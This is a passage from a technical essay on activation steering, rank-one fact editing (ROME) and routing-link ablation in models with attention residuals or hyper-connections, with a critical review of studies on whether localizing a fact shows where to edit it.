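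These edits also affect routing, and more broadly than in AttnRes. mHC computes its read, write and mixing weights from the normalised contents of all the streams together, as *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* explains, so a vector in one stream can change the weights of all four streams. A sigmoid keeps each read weight between 0 and 1, so reading can't amplify a vector in a single stream before the sublayer normalises its input.

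In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best stream to edit depends more on the layer than on the token. Zhao and colleagues at Huawei found that a given sublayer reads mainly from the same stream for 87% of the tokens in a text, on average. However, that main stream stays the same between neighbouring layers only 62.5% of the time, comparing attention with attention and feed-forward with feed-forward. The streams also mix little in the second half of the model, so a vector added to one stream there may hardly reach later sublayers that read mainly from another.

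Editing a sublayer's output avoids this choice, because the model's own write weights then distribute the change. DwarfStar 4 (DS4), a program built to run DeepSeek-V4-Flash, steers in this way. For a sublayer output y and a direction d of length 1, it computes

y_new = y − s (d · y) d

Setting s = 1 removes the output's component along d, and s = −1 doubles it. According to DS4's *Directional Steering*, the bundled example has a separate direction for each of the 43 layers, computed from 100 pairs of prompts that ask for the same information tersely or in detail. Asked why databases use indexes, the model wrote 136 words without steering, 67 with s = −1 and 140 with s = 1, so steering towards detail had almost no effect on this prompt. On another question, s = 2 lengthened the answer from 44 words to 171.

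These results come from single prompts, and in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Goedecke calls the feature very rudimentary because a user could just ask for a shorter answer. Still, they show that steering can work in a large mHC model. They reveal little about how far the effect of one edit spreads, since DS4 repeats the intervention in every layer. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) found that changing parameters can also work in an mHC model, the 320-billion-parameter GLM-5.3-Flash.

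### Spreading a vector over several layers

*Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (Zhao, 2026; not one of the Zhaos cited above) is the one steering study that refers to attention residuals, but it borrowed only their weighting formula and used models with ordinary residual streams. A pseudo-query scores the states of several layers, softmax turns the scores into weights, and each layer from the middle of the network onwards receives a share of the steering vector. The total strength is the same as when one layer receives the whole vector.

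The vector represented a concise style and was computed from a short description of that style. On 35 Chinese prompts with three random seeds each, adding the vector at one layer shortened answers by 18.9 characters, and spreading it across layers instead shortened them by 18.6 characters more (p = 0.003). The p-value is probably too low, because the test treats the three answers to each prompt as independent.

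The main comparison used untrained depth weights, so it suggests that spreading the vector helped, but not that attention over depth placed it well. A version with equal weights would have distinguished between these explanations.

Adding the whole vector at a later layer would have been another useful control. When Zhao added it at layer 12, the change in the model's state had a cosine similarity with the vector of 0.62 at that layer but only 0.18 at layer 23. The spread version adds part of the vector later, so that part has fewer layers in which to fade. Raising the strength at a single layer from 0.7 to 1.0 also shortened answers, to an average of 145 characters compared with 160 for the spread version, so spreading may just have the same effect as increasing the strength.

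Training the depth weights raised the final state's similarity to the vector from 0.027 to 0.283 on new prompts, but the training was set up to maximise that similarity. The comparison of answer lengths left out the trained weights, and its data seem to come from only one of the two models, Qwen3.5-0.8B. In the other, Qwen3-0.6B, steering had no significant effect on length (p = 0.22).

### Changing a stored fact

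Steering lasts only while someone applies it. To change a fact permanently, researchers often use rank-one model editing (ROME), which comes from the causal-tracing paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. ROME treats the second matrix of a feed-forward module, W, as a memory. The neuron activations k that the module produces for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, retrieve the output Wk. To make them retrieve a new output t instead, ROME sets

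W_new = W + (t − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C records which neuron activations are common in ordinary text. Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly t. The update has rank one, which means that it can only add multiples of a single vector, t − Wk, to the module's output.

If k = (1, 0), Wk = (2, 0), t = (0, 3), and C is the identity matrix for simplicity, the new matrix adds (−2, 3) to the output for this subject. The output for an activation of (0, 1) stays the same, but for (0.6, 0.8), which partly resembles k, the new matrix adds 0.6 × (−2, 3). In practice, C reduces this spillover for common activations.

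Meng and colleagues compute k by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over about 50 short random prefixes. They find t by gradient descent through the rest of the model, raising the probability of the new answer while penalising changes to what the model predicts after "{subject} is a".

In a standard transformer, later attention sublayers receive t at full weight and carry the information from the subject's last token to the end of the prompt. In AttnRes, an attention sublayer that gives the edited source a weight of 0.02 receives only a fiftieth of t. Since gradient descent runs through the routing as well, it can compensate in two ways:

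- It can make t longer. Length alone doesn't change the score, but the reader receives more of t, and so do readers that already gave this source a high weight.
- It can turn t towards later pseudo-queries. The readers then give the source more weight and everything else less, which might suppress other facts about the subject.

ROME's penalty on "{subject} is a" would prevent only some of this damage. A test of ROME on an AttnRes model should therefore compare the routing weights at the subject's tokens before and after the edit, and check other facts about the same subject.

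Oversized edits are already a problem in standard models. Benz and colleagues used ROME to make GPT-2 XL place China in Antarctica, and the model's perplexity on unrelated text rose 50-fold. The update's size and the divisor kᵀC⁻¹k were both about a thousand times outside their normal ranges. This can happen when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. AttnRes wouldn't shrink the oversized output from such an edit, because it normalises only the keys.

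ROME needs only a matrix that behaves like a memory, so it can be used in more than one architecture. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to several matrices in Mamba, a language model that doesn't use attention. ROME should be easier to apply to AttnRes than to Mamba, because AttnRes leaves the feed-forward module unchanged.

### Blocking access

AttnRes also allows edits that change where a sublayer reads without changing the stored information, for example by changing the sublayer's pseudo-query. Suppose a unit vector d represents a topic, and a source's key has a component of 2 along d. Subtracting 1.5d from the pseudo-query lowers that source's score by 3, so its weight relative to sources without the topic falls to a twentieth of its previous value. In K3, this edit changes at most 7,168 numbers, far fewer than a feed-forward matrix contains. But it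 affects every text in which a source contains d, so it suits broad topics better than single facts.

The other way is to block a link completely. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so this requires changing the program as well as the parameters. Javadov's ablation blocked links this way for whole groups of sources.

Blocking one link usually leaves many other routes open. Suppose an output is followed by three sublayers, A, B and C in order, before the model's final read. Information from the output can reach the final read directly or through any combination of the three sublayers, which makes eight routes. Blocking the link from the output to A closes four of them, but blocking the link to C closes only one. In models whose sources are running totals, later sources also contain copies of the output.

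Closing all eight routes doesn't delete the fact, because W produces the same output as before. A probe could read the fact from that output, and anyone with the parameters could reopen a route. Further training might also do so by moving the pseudo-query back. Other sublayers may store the same fact. Blocking access alone is therefore a weak method of unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). It could be more useful as a quick, reversible test of which connections a behaviour needs.

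### Does finding a fact show where to edit it?

ROME's designers used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit, assuming that the best place to change a fact is where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, had learned. They edited each fact at several layers and compared each edit's success with the causal tracing effect at that layer.

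Tracing results and edit success were almost unrelated. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, their correlation was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure is less informative than it sounds. On average, ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures at the last layer. Because success was so uniform elsewhere, no method of locating facts could have predicted much. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods, for which the choice of layer explained less, and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance. It did best when the edit had to restore the right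 answer despite noise in the subject's embedding, a task that closely resembles tracing itself.

They suggest that an edit can override a fact stored elsewhere: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Benz and colleagues report a case that fits this idea, in which they edited GPT-2 XL at layer 17 to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. "Germany" became the logit lens's top token by layer 24, which is 15 layers before the first sign of South Africa in the original model. The edit seems to have added a new, earlier route to an answer rather than updating the old one.

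A later paper, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, adds to these doubts. It searches for the best possible edit at a given location and describes a case in which successful edits seem to confirm a location that is clearly wrong. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) take up the same issue for methods that try to remove knowledge by changing only selected parameters. They point out that earlier evaluations were too weak to show whether such methods work.

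In *The Anatomy of an Edit*, Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026) propose studying the model after an edit instead of before it. They measured how much each attention and feed-forward sublayer contributed to the new and old answers in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B, before and after edits by four methods. In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers did most to promote the new answer, while both kinds of sublayer helped suppress the old one. This fits the account in which feed-forward modules retrieve a fact at the subject and attention carries it to the end of the prompt.

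They then built a steering method, MEGA, that acts on those middle and late layers without changing any parameters. On 120 edits in GPT-2 XL, MEGA averaged 0.96 over five tests, compared with 0.62 for ROME. Most of the gap comes from two tests in which the prompt casts doubt on the new fact. On the other three (the edited prompt, paraphrases and unrelated facts), MEGA averaged 0.93 and ROME 0.89.

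SAKE, a similar method that steers only the last layer, is a fairer comparison. It averaged 0.93 over all five tests, so choosing layers by attribution added at most 0.03. On a second set of facts, which also tests the consequences of an edit, MEGA tied with SAKE in GPT-2 XL and did worse than ROME in LLaMA2-7B. Cao and colleagues have good evidence about which sublayers carry an edited fact, but weaker evidence that knowing this improves edits.

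### Could routing weights close the gap?

Routing weights measure how strongly a sublayer's output reaches the sublayers that use it, which causal tracing in a standard transformer doesn't separate out. GPT-J may be easy to edit at almost any depth partly because every output reaches all later sublayers at full weight. In AttnRes, a sublayer whose output late attention hardly reads should be a poor place for an edit. The choice of layer should then matter more, and the best layer could differ from fact to fact.

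Tracing might also predict edits better in AttnRes, because restoring an output and editing it both act through the same routing weights. How much either can change therefore depends on the strength of the same links. The correlation between their effects could rise even if tracing were no better at finding where the model stores a fact.

On the other hand, ROME's gradient descent may find outputs that work despite weak links, in which case edits would again succeed almost anywhere. Routing weights are also an unreliable measure of importance, as Javadov's ablations showed. In a block model, they can't be used to identify the best sublayer to edit.

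Repeating the test of Hase and colleagues on two models that differ only in their residual connections could settle much of this. For each fact, researchers would record the routing weights that late attention gives to the edited output at the subject's last token, and check whether these weights predict the edit's success better than the choice of layer does. They would need a stricter measure of success than ROME's usual one, such as correct answers to paraphrased questions after an edit of limited size. Otherwise, nearly every edit might succeed in both models, leaving little variation for routing weights or tracing to predict.
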